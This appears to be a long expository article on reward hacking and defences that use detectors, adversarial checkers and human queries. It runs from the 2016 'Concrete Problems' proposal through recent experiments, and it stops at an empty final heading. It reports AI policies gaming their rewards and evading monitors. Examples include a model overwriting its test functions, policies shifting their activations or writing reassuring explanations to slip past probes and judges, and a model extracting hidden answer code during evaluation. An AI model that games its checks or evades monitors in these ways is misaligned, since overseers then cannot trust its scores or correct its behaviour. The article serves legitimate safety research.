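# Adversarial reward functions and agents that check each other as defences against reward hacking

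## Reward hacking and the proposal to make the reward an active opponent

Reward hacking happens when a machine-learning system earns a high score without doing what the designers of the score wanted. Researchers have observed it in video-game players, robots and language models. One family of defences goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a survey of accident risks in machine learning. The survey suggested that a second learner could look for errors in the score, or that designers could build a system from parts with different objectives that check each other.

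The systems at issue learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step, the system observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions. Training changes the policy to increase the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The average of that sum is the value of the policy, $J(\pi)$.

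Amodei and colleagues used the example of a robot that cleans an office. The true reward is a clean office, which is what its owners want. The robot has only an imperfect view of the office, so its designers give it a proxy reward for not seeing any messes. If the robot closes its eyes, it sees no messes and collects the full proxy reward. This is an exploit, a behaviour with high proxy reward and low true reward. Other proxies can also be exploited. A robot rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make messes, and one rewarded for using bleach can pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues argued that such cases come from general causes rather than from careless designers. One cause is that agents see only part of the world. Another is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure which tracks success under ordinary conditions stops tracking it once someone optimises the measure.

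### Learning the reward from people

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models learn the reward from human judgements. An annotator reads a prompt $x$ with two answers and marks the better one. A reward model, typically a language model with an extra output that produces a single number, then learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking by paired comparisons, connects scores to choices. Under it, the probability that the annotator prefers $y_a$ to $y_b$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

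$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_a) - \hat r(x,y_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice that the annotator made. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss on a single comparison is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. The loss drops to 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2. The annotators' choices constrain the scores only on answers like those they saw, so the reward model extrapolates on all others.

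The developers then train the policy to produce answers that score well. Because the scores become unreliable far from familiar answers, they usually add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy $\pi$ away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $\exp(\hat r(x,y)/\lambda)$ and rescales. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used this known form in its experiments. If the starting model produces an exploit once in a thousand answers, and the reward model scores it 5 points above everything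 else, the best policy produces it 13% of the time with $\lambda = 1$ and 96% of the time with $\lambda = 0.5$. The penalty limits every departure from the starting model, good or bad, because it contains no information about which high scores are mistaken.

### How proxy and true reward part

Measuring the damage from reward hacking requires a true reward that a computer can easily evaluate. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score, which the optimisation did not use.

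They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score; reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the average gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

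Here $\alpha$ determines the early gain and $\beta$ the loss that overtakes it, and each method has its own values. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so the loss grew more slowly as optimization increased.

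One riddle in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, the proxy picked a sponge, which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. From a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. The gold score declines on average, but not in every case. Sampling 30,000 answers to the same riddle produced one about potholes that both models scored well.

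The KL penalty made the policy stop sooner, but at any given distance from the starting model the gold score was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their training settings. They attributed most of the decline to answers that were out of distribution for the proxy. More importantly for adversarial defences, they did not expect to see policies that actively manipulate the proxy, because their models were too weak. They cautioned that the formulas might break down for stronger models.

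The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the policy directly on preference data. The same reinforcement-learning formula fitted their results, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled answers instead of reinforcement learning. They derived, and largely confirmed, that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. For their smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well as its square root. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by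 only about 40%. Their proof assumes that someone picks the pairs in advance, without knowing the rewards. A learner that looked for the reward model's mistakes and requested labels there would break that assumption, and Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection to future work.

The problem persists in current systems. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in others it included exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. Counting those attempts as failures, as METR normally does,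 gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these figures robust.

The tests were an evaluation, not the reward OpenAI used to train the model, so they are only indirect evidence about training. But they show how much a score can depend on the checker that produces it. METR added that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour in future models could be a bad sign, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

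### The 2016 proposal

Amodei and colleagues make the suggestion in a single paragraph headed "Adversarial Reward Functions", the first of ten approaches to reward hacking that they call preliminary. They observe that a learning system is already in an adversarial relationship with its reward function, because training pushes the system to exploit any error that increases its reward. The contest is uneven because the agent may be powerful, while the reward function is static and cannot respond to attempts to game it.

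Amodei and colleagues proposed making the reward an agent too, able to take actions and explore the environment. It would look for scenarios that the learning system rates as high in reward but a human labels as low. In the office, it might find the robot standing among the messes with its eyes shut, reporting a perfect score, and show the scene to a person. They compared the arrangement to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial examples and a second learns to tell them from real ones, so that each improves against the other. The comparison is loose because the second network has a stock of real examples to compare against, whereas the reward agent depends on a human to judge each scenario it finds, which is slow and expensive.

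The proposal requires the reward-checking agent to be "more powerful (in a somewhat subtle sense)" than the agent that seeks the reward. Amodei and colleagues did not explain the subtle sense. If they meant general ability, every strong system would need a stronger one to supervise it, and someone would then have to supervise the stronger system. A more hopeful reading is that the checker needs an advantage only at finding and recognising exploits. It can inspect what the policy does and ask a person, and recognising that the robot has closed its eyes is easier than inventing the trick. But a policy in training makes a vast number of attempts and needs to find only one gap. The checker also learns from its own objective, which can be wrong too.

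The paragraph also leaves open what should happen once the checker has found a bad scenario. One obvious option is to retrain the reward model on the human's label. Gao and colleagues analysed a milder version, in which developers periodically update the reward model with new human data but nobody searches for exploits. If developers split the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, and if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant from round to round, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. This result supports the complaint about static rewards, since updating recovers some of the loss associated with $\beta$. Updating does not correct the errors inside $\alpha$, such as random noise in the proxy's scores. Gao and colleagues did not test the assumptions, and they expected the formula to fail for very large $k$.

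Amodei and colleagues end the paragraph by extending the idea to systems whose parts have different objectives and check one another. This includes systems without a reward agent, such as one model that solves problems and another that is rewarded for finding mistakes. This broader proposal differs from the "multiple rewards" that the same list also recommends, where designers combine several scores for one agent. Amodei and colleagues ran no experiments on either form of the proposal. To test defences against reward hacking in general, they suggested simulated worlds in which an agent can distort its own perceptions, so that researchers could see whether it pursues the real goal or the appearance of it.

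### Why no fixed proxy is safe

A designer might hope to avoid the contest altogether by finding a proxy without exploits. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, showed how little room there is for that. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ exists for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

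Switching from one policy to the other raises the score under the first reward and lowers it under the second. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward when clean. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either always or never cleans a given room. If the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room, the second proxy is hackable too. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point by both measures, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom nine times in ten earns an average of 0.9 by the proxy and 1.9 in true reward.

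Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so a reward function amounts to a direction in the space of those frequencies. When two non-constant rewards rank policies differently, some step in that space raises a policy's value under one and lowers it under the other. Wherever a policy can change slightly in every direction, that step leads to another available policy. Restricting the set to policies that score nearly the best possible by the proxy, or to those that act almost deterministically, does not rule out hacking.

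Finite sets of policies do allow useful unhackable proxies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects the conditions by requiring that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on one line. But a neural network whose parameters vary continuously is not limited to a finite set of policies.

The result limits what any checker can guarantee. If a checker subtracts points when it suspects an exploit, the proxy minus the penalty becomes another fixed reward function once the checker's training stops, and the theorem still applies. The same argument holds for a checker that forbids certain actions, because all random mixtures of the remaining actions are still available. Skalse and colleagues concluded that designers must prevent hacking by limiting the possible policies or the optimisation, or else stop relying on reward maximisation. The theorem compares two fixed rewards,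 so it neither rules out a reward that keeps changing as the policy changes nor shows that such a reward would work.

It also does not show that hacking will occur. The definition counts every reversal, including harmless ones. For example, a dishwashing agent's proxy is hackable if the agent could in principle solve climate change while leaving the plates dirty. Skalse and colleagues conceded that the definition is arguably too strict, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects it on that ground. In practice, the important questions are how likely training is to reach a bad reversal and how much true reward would be lost, and both need experiments to answer. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that some hacking persists under any finite system of evaluation, and recommends improving coverage of the high-risk aspects of behaviour rather than trying to eliminate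 hacking entirely.

A checker can intervene at four places, which the office robot illustrates:

- Before an action: a detector recognises that the robot is about to cover its camera and blocks the movement.
- On the reward: the robot completes the episode, but a second model suspects that the high score is false and lowers it.
- On the reward model's data: a search turns up the closed-eyes episode, a person labels it as bad, and the reward model trains on the label.
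- Between agents: a second robot earns reward for each mess that it can show the first one missed.

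## Blocking or penalising actions with a detector trained on labelled examples

A policy that learns by trial and error usually has to do something bad before it can learn to avoid it. The office robot would have to cover its camera at least once. That is tolerable in an office, but not in a car learning to drive among pedestrians, so a human driver sits ready to take over. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a detector could learn from a few hours of examples to intervene as a human would, and then do so alone.

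### Learning a human's vetoes

Saunders and colleagues called an action catastrophic if the human overseer would not accept it under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Driving too slowly is a poor action, whereas hitting a pedestrian is a catastrophic one. They left the definition to the overseer's judgement instead of writing it down as a rule. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The policy proposes an action $a$ in the current state $s$, and the human looks at both before anything happens.
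2. If the action is catastrophic, the human sends a safe action $a^*$ to the environment instead, and the policy receives a penalty in place of its reward.
3. The software stores $s$ and $a$ with a label that records whether the human stepped in.
4. The researchers train a detector on these labels until it does well on examples that they held back from its training.
5. The human leaves, and the detector blocks actions for the rest of training and afterwards.

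The detector was a small convolutional network that took the game screen and the proposed action and produced a number between 0 and 1. The software blocked every action whose number exceeded a threshold. The researchers favoured a low threshold because missing a catastrophe is worse than blocking a harmless action, and they could raise it if the policy was unable to learn the game. Because the detector sits between the policy and the environment, it works with any learning method and can filter the actions of a different policy.

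Saunders and colleagues ran the experiment on three Atari video games. Losing at Atari does no real harm, so they designated one outcome in each game as a catastrophe. They chose only outcomes that a player can still avert at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. Two of the researchers acted as overseers for four to four and a half hours of slowed-down play. The detector then took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Without oversight, the policies caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

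| Game | Stipulated catastrophe | Outcome with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on Level 1 | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

The policies still learned to play well in Pong and Space Invaders. The Pong detector also missed nothing when applied to policies with other architectures and another learning algorithm. It even stopped a policy that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

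A less demanding alternative is to penalise catastrophes without blocking them. Saunders and colleagues tried this as a comparison, and in Pong they set the penalty higher than the most reward the policy could earn in an episode. The policy learned to avoid the forbidden zone most of the time but never completely stopped entering it.

To find out why, they counted how often the policy still attempted the blocked action in Pong with the detector in place, which was about once in a hundred episodes. The attempts continued when they removed the randomness from the policy's choices but let it keep learning, and stopped when they also switched learning off. They concluded that the policy was forgetting. Once it avoided the bottom of the screen, it received no more penalties there, and further training overwrote what it had learned until another catastrophe led it to relearn. Even after the policy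 had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. Blocking prevents the damage when the policy forgets, whereas a penalty comes only after the damage is done.

### How the Road Runner policy got past the detector

In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and collects points. Earlier researchers had found that the player can exploit the score by dying at the right moment to repeat part of Level 1, where points are easier to get than on Level 2. The score is therefore a proxy reward that favours a well-timed death, and the policy earns extra points from any such death that the detector fails to block.

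With the first Road Runner detector, the death rate stayed very low early in training, but after 16 million frames it climbed almost to the level of a policy with no oversight. Videos showed that the detector was still blocking the usual version of the exploit, but the policy had learned another, in which it ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues presumed that the detector missed these deaths because the position looked unlike those it was trained on.

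They described the policy as carrying out a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The policy needed no knowledge of the detector. As it tried different actions, a few deaths got past the detector and earned points, and training made those deaths more frequent. Amodei and colleagues had described this uneven contest a year earlier, between a policy that is still learning and a checker that has stopped. Incentive alone does not explain the failure, since the policy in Pong also had an incentive to get past its detector, and that detector held. One difference is that the forbidden zone in Pong has a single simple description, while deaths in Road Runner can look quite different from one another.

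The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the detector's training set of 20,000 frames, then retrained the detector. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, so mistakes by the human overseers had caused at least part of the gap. At the new rate, there would still be about 1,600 deaths over another 16 million frames.

### The price of labels

Rare catastrophes make a detector expensive to train. Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time $C$ as

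$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time the overseer needs for one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the detector must see, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophe among them. In Pong the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the policy attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and 120 examples were enough. The product is about 4.4 hours.

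That labelling time depended on starting with a clumsy policy. Once the Pong policy had learned to stay away from the bottom of the screen, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. An overseer who started with such a policy would need about 110 days of labelling to teach the detector the same simple rule. Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, where a policy may need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges. They suggested looking for catastrophes on purpose, so that the overseer sees more of them per hour, and calling on the overseer only when the policy enters unfamiliar situations.

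In robotics, human intervention has since become a common source of training data. *UniIntervene++* (2026) cites one system that treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward and another that stores the human's corrections for the policy to learn from. In most of these systems, a person still has to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the right movement. *UniIntervene++* gives those tasks to a second agent, which keeps learning alongside the policy, with the human as a backup. This continued learning at least avoids a weakness of the Road Runner detector, whose training ended long before the policy found the corner of the screen.

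### Penalising or dropping a language model's answers

A wrong answer from a language model in a well-isolated training environment does no harm by itself, so it can be checked after it is complete, in time to change what the policy learns from it. One method subtracts a penalty from the reward of each answer the detector flags. The other, called screening, removes flagged answers from the training data.

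Whether a penalty works depends on what each kind of behaviour earns on average. Suppose that a hack earns $R_h$ and honest work $R_0$, that the penalty is $p$, and that the detector flags a fraction $c$ of hacks and a fraction $f$ of honest answers. Honest work then pays better if

$$R_0 - pf > R_h - pc, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p\,(c - f) > R_h - R_0$$

Suppose a hack earns a reward of 1, honest work earns 0.6, and the penalty for being flagged is 1. A detector that catches 70% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest work reduces the average reward to 0.3 for hacking and 0.5 for honest work, so the policy does better by working honestly. But if another kind of hack also earns 1 and the detector catches it only 10% of the time, its average reward is 0.9. This is the highest of the three, so training moves the policy towards that hack.

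A bigger penalty would not help, because the detector flags this hack as often as it flags honest work. That makes $c - f$ zero, so the hack stays 0.4 ahead. The problem is also hard to see from the detector's overall catch rate. If 95% of the hacks early in training are of the common kind, the detector catches 67% of all hacks. As the policy shifts to the other kind, that figure falls towards 10%, even though the detector hasn't changed.

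With screening, hacks that the detector misses keep their full reward of 1, compared with 0.6 for honest work, so hacking remains attractive even if the detector removes most hacks. But the policy receives no penalties that could teach it what the detector reacts to.

### What happened when the policy could overwrite its tests

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested both options on Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters. The model had to solve programming problems, and the prompt named the function that would test its code. If an answer defined a function with the same name, that function replaced the real tests. The researchers did not tell the model about this loophole or train it to use it. They ran each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.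 Without a detector, the model learned to hack in all ten runs.

Wong and colleagues compared two realistic detectors. The first was a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while producing an answer. They trained it on data from other tasks. The second was a judge, a much larger language model that scored the answer using a general description of reward hacking. They set each detector's threshold to produce about 5% false positives on a validation set, and they made the penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution.

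Most runs ended in reward hacking anyway. The policy trained with the judge finished only slightly better at programming than before training, and the one trained with the probe finished slightly worse.

Wong and colleagues compared the real detectors with simulated ones, which they made by randomly flipping some of the correct labels to give accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%. The 90% and 70% detectors stopped hacks and preserved programming skill at least as well as the real ones, even though the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. A detector with random errors misses every kind of hack equally often, so the policy cannot find a kind that earns more reward. The probe and the judge make systematic errors, which the policy learned to exploit during training. Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work as part of the reward.

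Policies trained against the probe first got past it by turning to hacks that it had misjudged from the start, much as the Road Runner policy had. Later, when hacking was already common, their activations changed so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. Policies trained against the judge produced more hacks with reassuring explanations, which the judge was more likely to accept. Its accuracy fell by 43% over three of the runs. The accuracy of three other judges that had played no part in training fell by between 30% and 34% on the same answers, so a second judge would not have been an independent check. More capable judges were harder to get past. All four had scored about equally before training, but policies trained against the strongest went on to solve 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against the standard judge.

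Expected rewards under a penalty also explain some of the failures. Correct code earned 3 points, and any code that compiled earned another 0.5. With a simulated detector of 90% accuracy, a hack earned 0.8 points on average. When hacking usually took hold, the policy was solving about 35% of the problems, so an honest attempt earned about 1.25 points on average. On the same assumptions, an honest attempt earns less than a hack once the policy solves fewer than about 20% of the problems. If the policy cannot solve a problem at all, hacking has the higher expected reward even when the detector usually catches it.

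This suggests making honest work earn more reward, which Wong and colleagues did by adding easier problems to the training set. Without a detector, the share of runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%, and in runs where hacking did appear, it started about 70 training steps later. Extending the runs with easier problems from 400 steps to 800 made little difference, so the easier problems had not simply delayed hacking.

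Light or infrequent penalties failed even when the policy did not evade the detector, because hacking still increased its reward. Heavy penalties suppressed hacking more often, but the policy was then learning mainly about the detector's verdict. In the harshest setting, which doubled the penalty and scaled it with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into wrong answers. Screening with the probe prevented the changes in activations, though the policy could still use hacks that the probe had missed from the beginning. Screening with the judge brought no benefit.

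### Why an earlier experiment looked better

Wong and colleagues had published much more encouraging preliminary results from the same programming task in December 2025, with three runs for each setting. The policy hacked in 79% of its test answers when trained without a detector and in none when trained with a probe penalty, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. A simulated detector with 90% accuracy did worse. One of its three runs ended in hacking, and the average hacking rate was 15%.

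Three runs are few when outcomes vary this much, but that is probably not the whole explanation. The researchers had trained the earlier probe on examples of hacks from the same programming environment, and the later probe on other tasks. In the 2026 study they also built a probe from the hacks of three earlier runs, and it suppressed hacking well. When they repeated those three runs with the same order of training data, the policy's activations did not shift to avoid the probe. In runs with a new order the activations did shift, but hacking stayed low. A developer who already has examples of a hack can apparently stop it with a probe, but the evidence is weaker for hacks that nobody has seen.

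In the preliminary runs, screening did not eliminate hacking even with perfectly accurate labels. The hacking rate rose slowly and was 0.9% at the end. The labels covered only successful hacks, so failed attempts stayed in the training data, as did correct answers that also overwrote the tests. The policy kept overwriting tests during training, although it was never rewarded for a successful hack.

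For tasks outside programming, Wong and colleagues combined the measures that had helped. They lowered the threshold to catch more hacks, added easier problems, and used either a stronger judge or screening with the probe. In a medical chat task, the policy could exploit the reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. Both improved detectors reduced this by more than 22 percentage points compared with training without a detector, to the level of a policy trained where the exploit was not rewarded. In a task that rewarded detail in short biographies, the policy learned to invent facts. The improved judge cut this hacking by 86 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. The probe had recognised 68% of the biographies with invented facts in its own training data, but only about 30% of those the policy wrote during training.

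*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that models which learn to hack their training tasks can begin to misbehave in unrelated ways. Penalising hacks helped limit this wider misbehaviour in a large model, but the penalty relied on correct labels, which the developers of a new training environment will not usually have.

### Cheap detectors that read the policy's own activations

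A judge has to read every answer, which takes a lot of compute when training produces millions of them. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead built a detector from activations that the policy already computes while it writes code. The best version also used simple features of the finished files, and it took about 8 milliseconds per answer with no additional run of the language model. Other probes that ran the model again on a question about its honesty took more than 30 milliseconds.

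Jiang and colleagues also changed what the detector learns to recognise, by labelling any visible shortcut as a hack, whether or not it worked. If an agent deletes a failing test but a second test also fails, a label based on success counts this as no hack, even though the agent did what the developers want to prevent. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and had another language model label most of them.

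The measure for each detector was the chance that it scored a shortcut higher than an honest attempt at the same problem, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Where the agent could edit the tests, detectors trained on successful hacks reached between 0.13 and 0.65 on attempted shortcuts. Those at the lower end usually scored the honest attempt higher than the shortcut. The same designs reached 0.96 or more when trained on attempted shortcuts. This is consistent with the preliminary runs of Wong and colleagues, where hacking rose slowly despite screening and the labels had also left out failed attempts.

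Jiang and colleagues then set the reward to 1 for passing the visible tests, minus the detector's score times a weight. Without a penalty, 82–91% of passing solutions cheated. With a weight of 2 or 10, that share fell to 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. Only about 16% of attempts also passed a hidden set of tests, which means many honest passes were still incorrect programs.

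With a weight of 0.5 the penalty hardly worked, and 81% of passing solutions still cheated. At that weight, a shortcut that the detector identifies with full confidence still earns 0.5, while an honest attempt that fails earns nothing. At a weight of 1 both earn roughly the same, and cheating was at 30% after 120 training steps. In six longer runs it eventually fell to zero.

They also tried a penalty from a much simpler detector based only on which words appeared in the code. At first, it separated shortcuts from honest work well, scoring 0.96 on the policy's passing solutions. By step 240 its score had fallen to 0.14, and 46% of passing solutions in training used shortcuts again. The activation detector, which did not influence this training run, flagged 96% of the shortcuts that the word detector missed.

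These results are far better than what Wong and colleagues got from their standard probe, most likely because of the training data. Jiang and colleagues had more than 26,000 examples of shortcuts by the same model in the same kind of environment, which they obtained by prompting the agent to make the tests pass by any means necessary. When they first made the tests read-only without mentioning any shortcut in the prompt, the agent did not cheat in any of 160 attempts. Their experiment shows that a detector can keep suppressing familiar hacks for the 120 to 360 steps they tested. They did not test what would happen if the policy discovered a new kind of hack, or if an attacker were trained to find the detector's gaps.

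### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

AI companies also use activation detectors to raise alarms. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes an OpenAI system whose classifiers inspect the model's activations at every token the model produces. The classifiers pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimated that the system adds 20% to the computation needed for the model use it monitors. A detector that only alerts people does not lower the reward of the answers it flags, so training does not directly push the policy to evade it.

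The same consideration applies to the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. According to Wong and colleagues, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising what a detector reads in this reasoning can teach a model to hide it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's reinforcement learning guidelines of 29 September 2026 recommend that graders penalise attempts to exploit the training environment, but that automated graders should not see the chain of thought.

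OpenAI has not always followed this rule. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the company's admission that graders accidentally scored the reasoning during some of the training of recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it now measures how reliably monitors can spot unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before deployment.

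## Asking humans about the behaviour the reward model rates highest

The Road Runner detector failed because its labels came from before the policy discovered the corner of the screen. People can instead keep labelling while the policy trains, but they have time for only a tiny fraction of what it does. The 2016 proposal of Amodei and colleagues implies a rule for choosing that fraction, which is to show people the behaviour that scores highest. With a learned reward model $\hat r$, the procedure is a loop:

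1. Train $\hat r$ on an initial set of human labels.
2. Train the policy on $\hat r$ for a while, or search directly for behaviour $\tau$ with a high score $\hat r(\tau)$.
3. Show a person the highest-scoring behaviour that turned up.
4. Add the person's labels to the data and retrain $\hat r$.
5. Return to step 2, until the person agrees with the top scores or the budget for labels runs out.

Suppose a robot passes through 10,000 states, and the reward model rates 20 of them as successes, 15 wrongly. Asking humans about 50 randomly chosen states has about a 7% chance of including any of the 15 mistakes. Asking about the 20 top-rated states covers all of them. This method misses the opposite error, good behaviour with a low score, which lowers performance but which the policy can't exploit.

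### Labels gathered once and labels gathered throughout training

Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran a loop of this kind on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. Meanwhile, the policy trained on the current reward model, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. One robot learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

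To test whether the timing of the labels mattered, Christiano and colleagues repeated the training with comparisons gathered only at the start. They computed these labels from the true reward, which ruled out human error. The policies did poorly, and some behaved strangely. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. As the policy changed, it reached situations that the early clips did not cover, where it maximised only the part of the true reward that the reward model had captured. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback during training.

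They trained three reward models and chose the pairs of clips on which the three disagreed most, rather than the clips with the highest scores. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. Even a random choice, though, would tend to show people behaviour that the reward model rated highly, because all the clips came from a policy in training to maximise the predicted reward. The drawback is that people see an exploit only after the policy has started using it.

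Labels were already a large part of the cost. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computation. Each comparison took only a few seconds, but judging a long document or a large program takes much longer. Some later methods replace the person with a second reward model, which is cheaper but can also make mistakes.

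Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added expert demonstrations to the comparisons. In seven of nine games, their policies beat a policy that only imitated the experts, though the researchers also reported cases of reward hacking.

### Questions about a robot's apparent successes

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked a person about the images that their reward model scored highest. Their robot arm learned from camera images to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf. For each task, a person supplied 80 images of success. A classifier estimated the probability $p(y=1 \mid s)$ that an image $s$ showed a success, and the logarithm of that probability was the reward.

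At fixed intervals, the software selected one state from all those the robot had visited since the last question:

$$s_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{s}\; \log p(y=1 \mid s)$$

A person then answered yes or no. Singh and colleagues had also tried asking about the states where the classifier was least certain, a standard choice in machine learning, but that did not work well. They needed a classifier without false positives, which occur only among high-scoring states, but it did not have to be accurate everywhere.

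The experiment compared four sources of reward, including a classifier that never received new labels and a discriminator, which learns to tell the person's examples from the states the robot reaches. The table gives the success rate of each trained policy over ten trials.

| Task | Questions | Fixed classifier | Classifier with questions | Discriminator | Discriminator with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
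| Mug on coaster | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth over box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book on shelf | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The questions covered less than half a percent of the robot's time steps, and training took between 90 minutes and four hours. Adding questions to the plain classifier solved one task completely and another in part, and this is the most direct evidence here for asking about top-rated states. The perfect results in the last column are weaker evidence that questions expose exploits, because the discriminator in that version already treats every state the robot reaches as a negative example. The software therefore discarded the person's "no" answers and added only the states labelled "yes", so the questions helped by supplying new examples of success.

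### Questions about hypothetical behaviour

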